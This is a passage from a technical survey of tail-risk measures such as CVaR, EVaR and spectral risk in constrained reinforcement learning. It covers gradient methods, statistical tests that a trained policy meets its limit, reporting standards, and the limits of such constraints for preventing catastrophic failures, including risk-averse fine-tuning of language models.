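A larger β puts more emphasis on high costs. ERM is convex but not coherent, because it lacks positive homogeneity. At β = 0.01, Policy B has an ERM of 36. If the designer switches to units a tenth of the size, a coherent measure would rise tenfold to 360, but the ERM rises to 2,609. ERM also lacks subadditivity, since counting Policy B's cost twice raises the ERM from 36 to 222.

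According to *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024), ERM is the only risk measure based purely on the distribution for which step-by-step evaluation agrees with evaluating the total at once. An agent that minimises the ERM of its cost therefore doesn't have to remember past costs. This advantage disappears when ERM is a constraint on a reward-maximising agent. The constraint ERM(C) ≤ ℓ is equivalent to E[e^(βC)] ≤ e^(βℓ). A past cost of K multiplies the exponential of any later cost by e^(βK) but leaves the reward unchanged, so how much reward the agent should give up for safety depends on K.

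Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) restores coherence by choosing β automatically:

EVaR(C) = min over β > 0 of (1/β) × log( E[e^(βC)] / ε ).

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists EVaR as coherent and ERM as not coherent. For costs, *RASR* (2022) gives the ordering VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR. A limit on EVaR is the exponential version of Nemirovski and Shapiro's bound on the failure probability, and a limit on CVaR is the ramp version.

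*Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2020) describes EVaR's risk envelope as the set of distributions whose KL divergence from the true one is at most log(1/ε). The imagined adversary may choose any distribution in this set. For Policy B at ε = 0.05, it can raise the probability of a cost of 300 from 0.02 to about 0.86, compared with at most 0.40 under CVaR. The resulting EVaR is 261.

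Mean-semideviation adds a penalty for variation above the mean only:

ρ(C) = E[C] + a × √( E[((C − E[C])+)²] ), with a between 0 and 1.

For Policy B with a = 1, this is 10 + √(0.08 × 40² + 0.02 × 290²) = 52.5. The table compares the measures on the three policies that have the same CVaR.

| Measure | Policy B | B with every 0 raised to 50 | 1,500 in 0.5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.05 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
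| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.05 | 80 | 102.5 | 79 |
| Half CVaR at 0.05, half CVaR at 0.01 | 225 | 225 | 450 |
| Mean-semideviation, a = 1 | 52.5 | 90 | 113 |
| EVaR at 0.05 | 261 | 266 | 1,024 |

Adding the mean exposes only the everyday cost, and adding a smaller tail fraction exposes only the disaster. Mean-semideviation responds to both, but it has no tail fraction, so a user can't directly convert a tolerance for failure into a limit on it.

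### One gradient for every coherent measure

Tamar and colleagues derived a policy gradient that works for any coherent measure whose risk envelope the designer can write down. They minimise risk, but a constrained algorithm can use the same gradient multiplied by λ. The method follows from the fact that a coherent risk is the highest expected cost over the envelope:

1. Run N episodes and record each one's cost and score.
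2. Find the episode weights ξ that maximise the average of ξ × C, subject to the rules of the envelope. This is a convex program with N unknowns. The solver also returns a number ν, the multiplier on the rule that the weights average 1.
3. Average ξ × score × (C − ν) over the batch.
4. If the envelope's rules depend on the true probabilities, subtract a correction for each rule, equal to its multiplier times its gradient in the policy parameters.

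CVaR's only rule is that ξ lies between 0 and 1/ε, which does not involve the probabilities, so step 4 is not needed. The solver gives weight 1/ε to every episode above the VaR and 0 to every episode below it, and ν is the VaR. Step 3 then gives the average of score × (C − VaR)+ / ε, which is the CVaR gradient from earlier. An episode exactly at the VaR may get a fractional weight, but it adds nothing to the average because C − ν is 0.

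Tamar and colleagues write this result as an average over the episodes above the VaR and say that it also holds for discrete costs. It fails when the cost distribution has an atom at the VaR, because averaging over those episodes divides by their probability instead of by ε. For Policy B, this divides by 0.02 instead of 0.05 and makes the gradient 2.5 times too large, whereas the general theorem gives the correct size.

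EVaR does need step 4. At the minimising β, the weight is ξ = e^(βC) / E[e^(βC)], and steps 3 and 4 together simplify to the average of score × ξ / β.

Tamar and colleagues prove that the sampled gradient converges to the true one as N grows, under conditions that CVaR, mean-semideviation and spectral measures satisfy. Solving the convex program adds no tail episodes, so the gradient estimate is still noisy. For CVaR and spectral measures, sorting the batch gives the same answer, so the program is useful mainly for risk envelopes with no known solution.

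In their test, an agent chooses among three assets. Two have normally distributed returns, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and the other with mean 4 and standard deviation 6. The third has a heavy-tailed return with mean 3 and infinite variance, but its return is never below 1. An agent that maximised the mean minus the standard deviation chose the asset with mean 1, although the heavy-tailed asset is more likely to exceed any given return above 1. An agent that used the downside semideviation instead chose the heavy-tailed asset. Calculated directly, the second objective is 0.29, −0.24 and 1.64 for the three assets, so that agent chose the best asset under its objective.

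### Training under a spectral limit

When the thresholds are fixed, a spectral constraint limits the expected value of a known function of the cost return. As with CVaR, an agent whose state includes the cost so far can then treat the problem as an ordinary constrained one. Kim and colleagues base their algorithm, spectral-risk-constrained policy optimisation (SRCPO), on this split between choosing the thresholds and optimising the policy.

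The inner part finds a good policy for given thresholds. If the policy meets every limit, the update raises the reward, and otherwise it lowers the costs that are over their limits. No multiplier carries over from one update to the next. The outer part searches for the best thresholds. SRCPO maintains a probability distribution over possible thresholds, because adjusting a single set by gradient descent could get stuck. It shifts probability towards thresholds whose policies have a high reward after subtracting a penalty for violations. A single network that takes the thresholds as input represents all the policies.

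Kim and colleagues prove that SRCPO converges to a globally optimal policy, whereas Chow and colleagues prove convergence only to a local optimum. Kim and colleagues' proof requires a finite number of states (each of which includes the cost so far), actions and candidate thresholds. It also requires that, for each set of thresholds, some policy is strictly within the limits.

The outer search can violate that last condition, because under a CVaR limit no policy is feasible when the threshold η exceeds the limit ℓ. In the Safety Gymnasium experiments, the limit is 2.5 and the thresholds range from 0 to 100, so at least 97.5% of the range violates the condition. The proof for the outer search nevertheless assumes that the inner part converges for every candidate. Capping η at ℓ would remove most of these cases.

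The theoretical convergence rate for the inner part is also very slow. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the lost reward falls below 1 only after about 4 trillion updates.

SRCPO approximates smooth weights with a step function, which has five steps in the experiments. CVaR needs no approximation. For other measures, the error bound is inversely proportional to the number of steps, but it is loose. With five steps, a cost of at most 1 per time step and γ = 0.99, the bound for the power measure at ε = 0.1 is 200, twice the largest possible cost return.

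Kim and colleagues compared SRCPO with five other methods under CVaR limits at ε = 0.25, on four Safety Gymnasium tasks and two walking-robot tasks with three limits each. SRCPO had the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the cost threshold on every task. The evidence is weaker than it sounds:

- The plots judge safety by the average cost per step, not by CVaR.
- Each method had only five seeds, and the shaded bands show a half or a fifth of a standard deviation.
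- Kim and colleagues removed the cost-so-far state from SRCPO and CVaR-CPO to make the comparison fair to the other methods, so the experiments did not test the version that the theorem covers.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence for choosing a measure other than CVaR. Kim and colleagues trained policies on one navigation task under CVaR, the power measure and the Wang measure, whose weights grow without limit towards the worst outcomes. They ran each policy for 500 episodes. Among policies with similar average costs, the CVaR policy had the widest gap between its median and 99th-percentile costs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to CVaR weighting all outcomes in the tail equally. But at the same ε, the power measure is never stricter than CVaR, because its weights never exceed 1/ε. Its advantage appears only when the designer picks a smaller ε for it.

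### Optimized certainty equivalents on per-step cost

An optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) generalises the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula by replacing the ramp with another function g:

ρ(C) = min over η of η + E[g(C − η)].

Setting g(x) = (x)+ / ε gives CVaR, and g(x) = (e^(βx) − 1) / β gives ERM. A g with slope 0.5 below zero and 10.5 above it gives the earlier half-and-half measure.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* applies such measures to the cost of a single step, drawn at random with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ for step t. For a fixed η, the penalty at each step depends only on that step's cost, so any standard algorithm can train the policy without adding the accumulated cost to the state. However, late steps have little weight. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, a cost of 1 can add 0.2 to the CVaR at the first step but only 0.0013 at step 500.

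The duality result starts from a fixed η. The problem is then an ordinary constrained MDP, and a known theorem says that the multiplier method reaches the constrained optimum if some policy meets the limits with room to spare. The paper extends this to the best η, provided that the same condition holds throughout a range of thresholds around it:

best constrained reward = max over η of [ min over λ of (max over policies of L) ].

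The condition is easy to check under a CVaR limit if a zero-cost policy exists. That policy has F(η) = η for every η ≥ 0, so it strictly satisfies the limit at every threshold 0 ≤ η < ℓ. Using a neural-network policy adds a gap proportional to its approximation error divided by 1 − γ. The result does not justify moving λ outside the maximum over η.

After each round of PPO training, the algorithm takes a small step in η and λ. The paper proves convergence to a nearly stationary point, assuming that the objective is smooth and the policy solver's error is bounded. In the worst case, halving the target error takes 256 times as many rounds.

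In the experiments, noise was added to the robot's actions, and training lasted 5 to 18 million steps. The navigation results are averages over the last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

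The costs fell to zero, but on Button the agent also lost 89% of its reward. These tasks cannot show a benefit from tail sensitivity, because the step cost is either 0 or 1, and for such costs any CVaR limit ℓ below 1 is equivalent to a limit of εℓ on the average cost. The only baseline was PPO without a constraint, so the results don't show whether a strict limit on the average cost would have done as well.

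The speed-limit tasks are a better test because speed varies continuously. After training, η matched the upper quantile of the agent's speed over 100 episodes, as it should at the minimum. The paper reports that the reward became steadier during training and that the step sizes for η and λ needed tuning.

### What each measure costs

| Measure | Extra variables | Data behind the risk gradient | Settings besides ℓ |
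|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | One threshold | Worst ε of episodes | ε |
| Mean plus CVaR | One threshold | All episodes, with extra weight on the worst ε | ε and the mixing weight |
| Spectral, M steps | Up to M − 1 thresholds | Depends on the steps; the smallest tail fraction is the noisiest | Height and position of each step |
| ERM | None | All episodes, but the highest costs dominate | β, which depends on the units |
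| EVaR | β | Same as ERM | ε |
| Mean-semideviation | An estimate of the mean | All episodes, with extra weight above the mean | a |
| Other coherent measures | N weights and their multipliers, solved again at every update | Depends on the envelope | The envelope's rules |
| CVaR of per-step cost | One threshold | Worst ε of steps | ε |

All of them also need a multiplier λ or a substitute for it, such as SRCPO's switching rule. SRCPO adds a learning rate for the threshold distribution and a penalty size. On one navigation task, SRCPO took 9 hours 52 minutes to train, compared with 4 hours 44 minutes for CVaR-CPO and 6 hours 17 minutes for CPPO.

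Estimating EVaR can take more samples than one might expect. If the cost return C is exponential with mean 10 and ε = 0.05, the minimising β is about 0.083. At that β, e^(βC) has a finite mean but infinite variance, so the estimation error does not shrink at the usual 1/√N rate as the batch grows. Capping the cost return makes the variance finite, though it can still be very large.

Adding the mean to CVaR adds the least overhead, since it needs no new threshold or extra episodes. Adding a CVaR at 0.01 to one at 0.05 requires more sampling, because the smaller tail contains a fifth as many episodes.

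## Checking that a trained policy meets the constraint

Training aims at the constraint but rarely guarantees it, and several of the methods above finished outside their own limits. Before relying on a policy, the designer should therefore test it separately:

1. Freeze the policy. Save the network weights and, if the policy takes a remaining budget as input, the starting value of η. If the deployed policy will always take its most likely action, test it that way.
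2. Write down ε, ℓ, the number of test episodes n, and δ, the tolerated chance of accepting a policy that breaks the limit, such as 0.05.
3. Run n fresh, independent episodes and record each cost return.
4. Estimate the CVaR from the worst εn episodes.
5. Calculate an upper confidence bound, a number that is at least the true CVaR in at least a fraction 1 − δ of such tests.
6. Accept the policy only if the bound is at most ℓ.

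Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, show that this test accepts a violating policy with probability at most δ, because it does so only when the bound falls below the true CVaR. The complexity of the robot or simulator doesn't matter, because the test uses only a list of costs. Comparing the estimate itself with ℓ gives no such guarantee, since a policy whose CVaR is slightly above ℓ would pass about half the time.

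However, the probability that an accepted policy is unsafe can be much higher than δ. Suppose a designer tests 100 policies, 90 of which violate the limit, and the test accepts 5% of the violators and half of the others. On average it accepts 4.5 policies that violate the limit and 5 that meet it, so nearly half of the accepted policies are unsafe. If a training method rarely meets its limit, the designer needs a smaller δ.

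### Why the training log is not enough

The CVaR in a training log is usually computed from the same batch used to set the threshold, so it is too low on average. It is also noisy when the tail contains few samples.

The log also mixes many policies, because the policy changes after every batch and η lags behind it. Suppose the CVaR swings between 15 and 35 as λ rises and falls. The average in the log is 25, which meets a limit of 25, but the saved weights may belong to a policy with a CVaR of 35. Many agents also take random actions to explore during training and stop doing so afterwards, which can raise or lower the cost.

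Picking the best of several runs is another source of error. In the earlier example with exponential costs, a policy above the limit appeared to meet it in more than one batch in five. If 30 seeds all produced such a policy, at least one would appear to comply with probability above 99%.

### An upper bound on CVaR

Vincent and colleagues use a bound from Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*. It requires a cap M, a cost that no episode can exceed. Let

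g = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of episodes above any cost level is at most the share in the sample plus g. This holds for all levels at once and for every distribution. The worst case consistent with it takes a probability g away from the cheapest episodes and moves it to M. The bound is the CVaR of that altered distribution:

bound = [ g × M + (ε − g) × T ] / ε,

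where T is the average cost of the worst fraction ε − g of the sample. If g is at least ε, the bound is M.

Take Policy B, with a cap of 300, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. Suppose that 10,000 test episodes match its probabilities exactly, so 200 cost 300 and 800 cost 50. Then g = 0.0122, and the worst 0.0378 of the sample contains all the 300s and some of the 50s. The bound is

(0.0122 × 300 + 0.02 × 300 + 0.0178 × 50) / 0.05 ≈ 211.

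With a limit of 200, the test would reject Policy B, although its true CVaR is 150. With 100,000 episodes, the bound falls to 169 and the policy passes. A rejection can therefore mean that the test used too few episodes.

With 1,000 episodes, the bound is 300, which is no better than the cap. In general, the bound can't fall below M until n exceeds ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), even if every episode has zero cost. This threshold is about 600 episodes at ε = 0.05 and 15,000 at ε = 0.01.

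For a simulated swimming robot, Vincent and colleagues recomputed the bound 1,000 times from fresh sets of 100 episodes, with a tail fraction of 0.3 and δ = 0.2. The bound held at least as often as guaranteed, but they describe it as somewhat loose at that sample size.

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) notes that the margin in an earlier bound by Brown (2007) grows like 1/√ε as the tail fraction ε shrinks, whereas the margin in the 2019 bound grows like 1/ε. But Brown's bound requires a continuous cost, so it doesn't cover a cost that counts violations. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) essentially replaces the full range of the cost with the CVaR in the error term, which helps when the CVaR is far below the cap. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still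 describes the 2019 bounds as state of the art and derives them as a special case of a more general result.

### A tighter bound for rare, severe costs

The gap g is the same at every cost level, which makes it wider than necessary when high-cost episodes are rare. A designer who fixes one cost level a before the test can instead count the episodes whose cost exceeds a and use the binomial distribution.

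Suppose k of the n episodes cost more than a. Let q be the largest probability for which k or fewer such episodes would still occur with probability at least δ. Vincent and colleagues prove that the true probability is at most q with confidence 1 − δ. Now count every episode above a as costing M and every other episode as costing a. If q is at most ε, this gives

CVaR ≤ [ q × M + (ε − q) × a ] / ε.

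If 20 of 1,000 test episodes of Policy B have a cost of 300, then q ≈ 0.029, and with a = 50 the bound is (0.029 × 300 + 0.021 × 50) / 0.05 ≈ 195. The table compares the two methods on a sample whose frequencies match Policy B's probabilities.

| Test episodes | 2019 bound | Bound from one cost level |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 195 |
| 10,000 | 211 | 162 |
| 100,000 | 169 | 154 |

Policy B suits this method because no cost lies strictly between 50 and 300. If costs were spread over that range, the method would count a cost of 60 as 300 and could give a looser bound than the 2019 one. The value of η at the end of training is a reasonable choice for a. Choosing the level, or the better of the two bounds, after seeing the test results would invalidate the guarantee.

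*Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to bound averages. It sets the level at the highest cost in the sample and assigns the cap to the small probability that may lie above it. The method extends beyond CVaR because many other coherent measures can also be written as an average minimized over extra variables.

### Why every bound needs a cap

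Suppose a policy incurs zero cost in all 1,000 test episodes. A failure with probability 0.003 per episode would still go unseen in about 5% of tests of this size, since 0.997 to the power 1,000 is about 0.05. If each failure has a cost of 300, it adds 0.003 × 300 / 0.05 = 18 to the CVaR at ε = 0.05, and if each has a cost of 30,000, it adds 1,800. The test results are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge from outside the test.

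Vincent and colleagues make the general argument that for any finite bound computed from a sample, there is a distribution with a small probability of a cost so large that the true CVaR exceeds the bound. The same applies to the mean. The bound therefore needs either a cap on the cost or an assumption about how fast the tail shrinks, such as the sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential tails in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018). A designer can rarely check such an assumption, because a thousand episodes provide almost no information about costs that occur once in 10,000.

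The discussion in the 2019 paper incorrectly states that the upper bound does not depend on the cap. Thomas later corrected the sentence to state that the bound does not depend on the lower limit on the cost, which is true. A designer who followed the original sentence might set the cap carelessly.

Some tasks cap the cost of an episode. In the Safety-Gymnasium running tasks, the cap is 1,000 and the usual limit is 25. If the designer applied that limit to the CVaR at ε = 0.05, a policy tested on 1,000 clean episodes would fail, because the binomial method with a = 0 would give a bound of about 60. The policy would need about 2,400 clean episodes to pass, or about 960,000 with the 2019 bound.

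When a task's cost has no natural cap, Vincent and colleagues suggest clipping it. The bound then applies only to the clipped cost. If a crash has a cost of 30,000 and the designer clips at 300, the CVaR of the real cost can exceed a bound of 18.

VaR needs no cap, because it does not depend on how large the costs beyond it are. With 1,000 episodes, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the 39th-highest cost is a valid upper bound on the VaR. At the same ε and δ, as few as 59 episodes are enough, and the bound is then the highest cost among them.

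All these guarantees cover only the conditions that the test episodes sample. Vincent and colleagues allow for a limited mismatch between the simulator and reality. If the real probability of exceeding any cost level may be up to α higher than in the simulator, the designer adds α to g. With a cap of 300 and ε = 0.05, an α of 0.01 can raise the bound by as much as 60.

### Testing more than one policy

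A confidence bound no longer holds with its stated confidence if the designer tests many policies and keeps the one with the lowest bound. Vincent and colleagues give the example of 100 identical policies, each with its own test episodes, where the lowest bound belongs to the policy that had the luckiest episodes. With m independent tests, the guaranteed confidence for the selected policy falls from 1 − δ to (1 − δ)ᵐ, which is 21% for 30 seeds at δ = 0.05.

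One experiment tested the effect on a simulated robot hand turning an egg of uncertain weight and friction. For each of 20 candidate plans, 30 runs were used to compute an upper bound on the VaR at a tail fraction of 0.3, with an allowed error probability of δ = 0.2. Over 500 repetitions, the lowest uncorrected bound was below the true VaR more than 20% of the time. Correcting for the number of plans kept the error rate at or below 20%.

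The correction replaces δ with 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m) in each test, where m is the number of seeds. For 30 seeds, this lowers δ from 0.05 to 0.0017. With 1,000 clean episodes and a cap of 300, the binomial bound rises from 18 to 38.

Choosing a seed on one set of episodes and testing only that seed on a new set usually requires fewer episodes than testing every seed. The test needs no correction because it covers a single policy. If the policy fails and the designer tries the next seed, retrains, or adds episodes until the bound drops, each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The designer can allow for this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing δ by it. This division is also valid when all candidates face the same simulated conditions and their results are therefore not independent.

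### What a report should state

| State | What its absence can hide |
|---|---|
| Tail fraction ε | Whether "0.95" is a tail fraction or a confidence level. |
| Limit ℓ | A limit that moved during training, or that someone chose after seeing the results. |
| Quantity constrained | Whether the cost belongs to a step or an episode, and whether it is discounted. |
| Number of test episodes | How little a good result may mean. Twenty clean episodes give an estimated CVaR of 0, but a policy that fails 14% of the time produces such a record about once in 20 tests. |
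| Share of seeds that comply | An average that meets the limit although many individual policies break it. |
| Worst cost seen | Rare disasters that the CVaR averages in with milder episodes. |
| Reward given up | A policy that complies by doing almost nothing. |

The share of seeds that meet the constraint matters because a deployed policy comes from a single seed. In Tangri and Calliess's IcyLake experiment, CVaR-CPO matched the 2% tolerance on average, but only about half of its seeds complied. Those figures cover the second half of training, so they don't measure the share of finished policies that would pass a separate test.

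The worst observed cost is more useful when reported with the cap. If the worst cost was 40 and the cap is 1,000, most of the confidence bound may come from costs that never occurred. If the worst cost equals the cap, the episode's cost might have been higher without a time limit or clipping.

To judge how much reward the constrained policy gives up, a reader needs two baselines trained on the same budget, one with no constraint and one with a limit on the average cost. The difference in reward between the constrained policy and the second baseline is the amount given up to control the tail in particular.

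The report should also state the confidence level, the cap, the type of bound and the number of policies tested. An entry for Policy B could read as follows (the seed and reward figures are invented): "The constraint is on the CVaR of undiscounted cost per episode, with ε = 0.05 and ℓ = 200. The estimate from 100,000 fresh episodes is 150, and the 95% upper bound (Thomas and Learned-Miller) is 169. The cap is 300 and the worst cost was 300. We tested one policy, chosen on separate episodes; 22 of 30 seeds pass the same test individually. Reward is 18% below that of the unconstrained policy and 7% below that of the mean-constrained one."

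## Whether tail-risk constraints prevent catastrophic failures of AI systems

Ying and colleagues present CVaR as a response to "catastrophic failures" of learned policies, and papers on language models give the same motive. This section uses the term for failures so severe that even one is unacceptable, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's computers. A test on fresh episodes can show that a policy meets its limit, but only for the costs the designer measures and the conditions the test reproduces, and catastrophic failures may fall outside both.

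The argument for a CVaR constraint is that it bounds how often a catastrophe can happen. If costs are never negative, limiting the CVaR to ℓ means that a catastrophe of cost M can happen in at most a fraction εℓ/M of episodes. With ε = 0.01, ℓ = 100 and M = 1,000,000, that is at most one episode in a million. If the designer instead assigns a catastrophe a cost of a billion, the bound falls to one in a billion.

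The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on five premises:

- The cost signal includes the catastrophe.
- The catastrophe can happen in training.
- It happens often enough for training to sample it.
- Its cost is a finite number that the designer can compare with ordinary costs.
- Deployment resembles training.

### Harms that the cost signal leaves out

A cost function includes only the harms its designer thought of. If a warehouse robot's cost counts only blocked aisles, a shift in which the robot pushes a shelf onto a worker may cost 1, for the aisle the shelf now blocks. The CVaR of that cost can be well within its limit however often this happens.

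The designer can instead ask people to judge whole episodes and train a cost model on their judgements. This covers harms that nobody listed in advance, but only those that a judge notices. It also changes what the cost means, because the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, learns costs from comparisons between pairs of outcomes. If two outcomes differ in cost by d, the model predicts that a judge will call the higher-cost one worse with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). At d = 10 this probability is 99.995%, so training on the comparisons barely pushes the two costs further apart.

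The learned cost therefore reflects how reliably people agree on which outcome is worse, and gives little information about how much worse it is. Suppose judges always rate a recipe for a weapon as worse than an insult, and an insult as worse than a polite refusal. The model might give the three costs of 20, 10 and 0. With ε = 0.01 and a CVaR limit of 5, one response in 400 could then contain the recipe and still be within the limit.

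### One episode in a million

A catastrophe with a correctly specified cost of 1,000,000 and a probability of one in a million per episode adds 0.000001 × 1,000,000 / 0.01 = 100 to the CVaR at ε = 0.01. But a batch of 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance (0.999999^10,000) of containing no such catastrophe. Even the 500,000 episodes per iteration in the 2018 optimal stopping experiment would include one only 39% of the time.

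Suppose the other costs give a CVaR of 60 and the limit is 100. The catastrophe raises the true CVaR to about 160, so the policy violates the constraint. In 99 batches out of 100, however, the estimate is 60. In the remaining batch, the catastrophe is one of the 100 episodes in the tail and the estimate is about 10,060. The estimate is accurate only when averaged over many batches.

With a step size of 0.01, λ falls by 0.4 after each ordinary batch. The first catastrophe occurs after about 100 batches on average, and by then λ has probably reached 0. Since the policy update uses the old λ, the catastrophic episode gets no penalty. λ then jumps to about 100 and takes about 250 batches to fall back to 0, and in most of those batches the penalty applies only to ordinary costs. A second catastrophe during that time would produce an update large enough to wreck the policy. Capping λ or the update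 size prevents this, but then the catastrophe is no longer penalized in full.

Testing does not fill the gap. If the cost is capped at 1,000,000, the 95% upper bound on the CVaR is still about 30,000 after 10,000 episodes without a catastrophe. It takes three million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. The Cantelli constraint of Tangri and Calliess does not solve this problem, because a rare catastrophe makes its variance estimate just as unstable.

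Importance sampling can help if the designer knows what triggers the catastrophe, since a simulator that makes the trigger 10,000 times as common would produce about 100 catastrophes per batch. This fails if nobody has identified the trigger, or if the catastrophe depends on a rare choice by the policy itself.

The simulator must also be able to produce the event. An agent that trains without a network connection cannot attack another company's servers, so the event has zero probability in training and contributes nothing to CVaR. Training on real systems would make the event possible, but this is worse, because the agent could then learn to avoid the catastrophe only by causing it, probably many times.

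### Putting a number on a catastrophe

Assigning an infinite cost to a catastrophe does not solve the problem. Neural-network policies usually choose actions through a softmax, which gives every action a positive probability. If any sequence of actions leads to the catastrophe, every such policy has a positive probability of causing it, so its CVaR is infinite and it cannot meet any finite limit.

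If a catastrophe has a finite cost, training can trade its probability against smaller costs. At ε = 0.01, a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 1,000,000 adds as much to the CVaR as an extra cost of 100 in each of the worst 1% of episodes. Training will exchange one for the other whenever that increases reward, so the designer has to be willing to accept the trade.

The right cost M also depends on the scale of deployment. With ε = 0.01 and ℓ = 100, the permitted probability of a catastrophe is 1/M per episode. At M = 1,000,000, an operator who runs a million episodes a day allows an average of one catastrophe a day. Keeping the chance of any catastrophe over a billion episodes below one in a thousand requires a probability of about 10⁻¹² per episode, so M must be about 10¹². A probability that small can't be verified by sampling.

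Averaging over episodes also assumes that later episodes will happen. A company can offset a loss on one robot with earnings from the others. But if a failure would end the whole programme, or harm people who gain nothing from it, even an accurate average is the wrong summary.

### When deployment differs from training

The best theoretical argument for CVaR is that it can bound a policy's mean cost when deployment differs from training. By the dual form of CVaR, a policy that meets the limit ℓ in training has a mean cost of at most ℓ in deployment, as long as no kind of episode becomes more than 1/ε times as common (100 times at ε = 0.01).

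The guarantee covers only the mean in deployment. To control the tail as well, the designer can train at a smaller ε. If deployment makes any kind of episode at most 5 times as common, the CVaR at 0.05 in deployment is at most the CVaR at 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 in training, because the factor of 5 multiplies the reweighting of up to 20 times already allowed by the CVaR at 0.05. Policy B has a CVaR of 300 at 0.01. If its episodes that cost 300 rise from 2% to 10%, its CVaR at 0.05 rises from 150 to 300, which is the most the bound allows.

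Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, express the same idea in terms of the environment's transition probabilities. An adversary may multiply each transition probability by some factor, provided that the probabilities still sum to 1 and the product of the factors along any episode is at most 1/ε. They state that the highest expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR, and describe being risk-sensitive as "equivalent to being robust against model perturbations". This result concerns a fixed policy, so the flaw that Hau and colleagues found in the paper's planning algorithm does not affect it.

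As printed, the result lets the adversary's factors depend only on the time and the current state, and the equality can then fail. Suppose an agent passes two independent hazards, each with cost 1 and probability 0.5, and the state between them does not reveal whether the first occurred. At ε = 0.75 the CVaR is 1.33, but this adversary can raise the expected cost only to 1.17. Equality requires an adversary whose factors can also depend on the history. The error is harmless for safety, because CVaR is still an upper bound on the expected cost that the weaker adversary can cause.

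In long episodes, the guarantee covers only much smaller changes to the transition probabilities at each step, because the adversary has one budget for the whole episode. At ε = 0.05, the adversary can make one transition 20 times as likely. If it instead makes one transition at every step 0.3% more likely, an episode that takes that transition 1,000 times in a row becomes about 20 times as likely, which uses the whole budget. A slightly miscalibrated sensor could cause a larger shift. The policy might not fail in that case, but the guarantee would no longer cover it. Chow and colleagues note that nested risk corresponds to an adversary with a new budget at every step, and they call that approach very conservative.

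Neither version covers events that never occur in training, because the adversary multiplies probabilities and an event with probability zero stays at zero. The bound of Ying and colleagues does allow new transitions, because it measures how much probability moves, not the factor by which each probability changes. But the bound depends on the value of the worst state, which may be unknown if training never visited that state.

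Deliberate attacks are the hardest kind of shift. If a one-in-a-million failure becomes a hundred times as common, it adds no more to the mean cost than the 100 it already adds to the CVaR. But a malicious user who discovers what triggers the failure can cause it every time, a millionfold increase that raises the mean cost of those episodes to 1,000,000.

### What researchers have tried on language models

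Most recent work on tail risk in AI systems concerns language models. Developers usually train their behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model without moving too far from its starting point. An episode is one response to one prompt, and each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action.

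Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, train on the worst responses in each batch. Like Greenberg and colleagues, they start with the full batch and gradually narrow training to the worst responses. Their main tests use GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. One task is to continue a film review in a positive tone, and two others are to continue a possibly toxic text without toxicity. They average the scores on the hardest prompts in a sample of 5,000 over three training runs, and higher scores are better.

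| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw comments | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The improvement on toxicity is clear, but the improvement on film reviews is within the spread between runs. The method also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 44.3 to 47.4 on the reviews. In a single run on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the method improved the review score from −1.51 to −1.11.

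These results provide little evidence about catastrophes. The paper's comparison of settings uses tail fractions from 0.2 to 0.4, and the method maximises a tail average without limiting any cost. The update also differs from the CVaR gradient, which makes every tail response less likely. Chaudhary and colleagues apply PPO to the selected responses, with a critic that learns only from those responses, so a response that scores above the critic's prediction becomes more likely. The method is closer to ordinary RLHF with extra training on hard prompts, which may be why it helps on them.

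Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes the tail fraction as an input, so that an operator can choose the level of caution for each use. A second network predicts the threshold η from the prompt and the tail fraction. They trained at fractions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the values in between. On a task covering 19 categories of harm, with a 70-million-parameter model, the single model's safety score at a fraction of 0.2 was 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a policy trained separately for that fraction. They also trained a separate threshold-based policy for each fraction, and these policies beat the method of Chaudhary and colleagues in most cases.

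Their objective calculates a CVaR over the possible responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts, which can hide dangerous prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always leads to a cost of 100 and the others always have zero cost. The average of the per-prompt CVaRs is 0.1 at every tail fraction, while the CVaR over all episodes at ε = 0.01 is 10. An operator who fears a few bad prompts needs the CVaR over all episodes.

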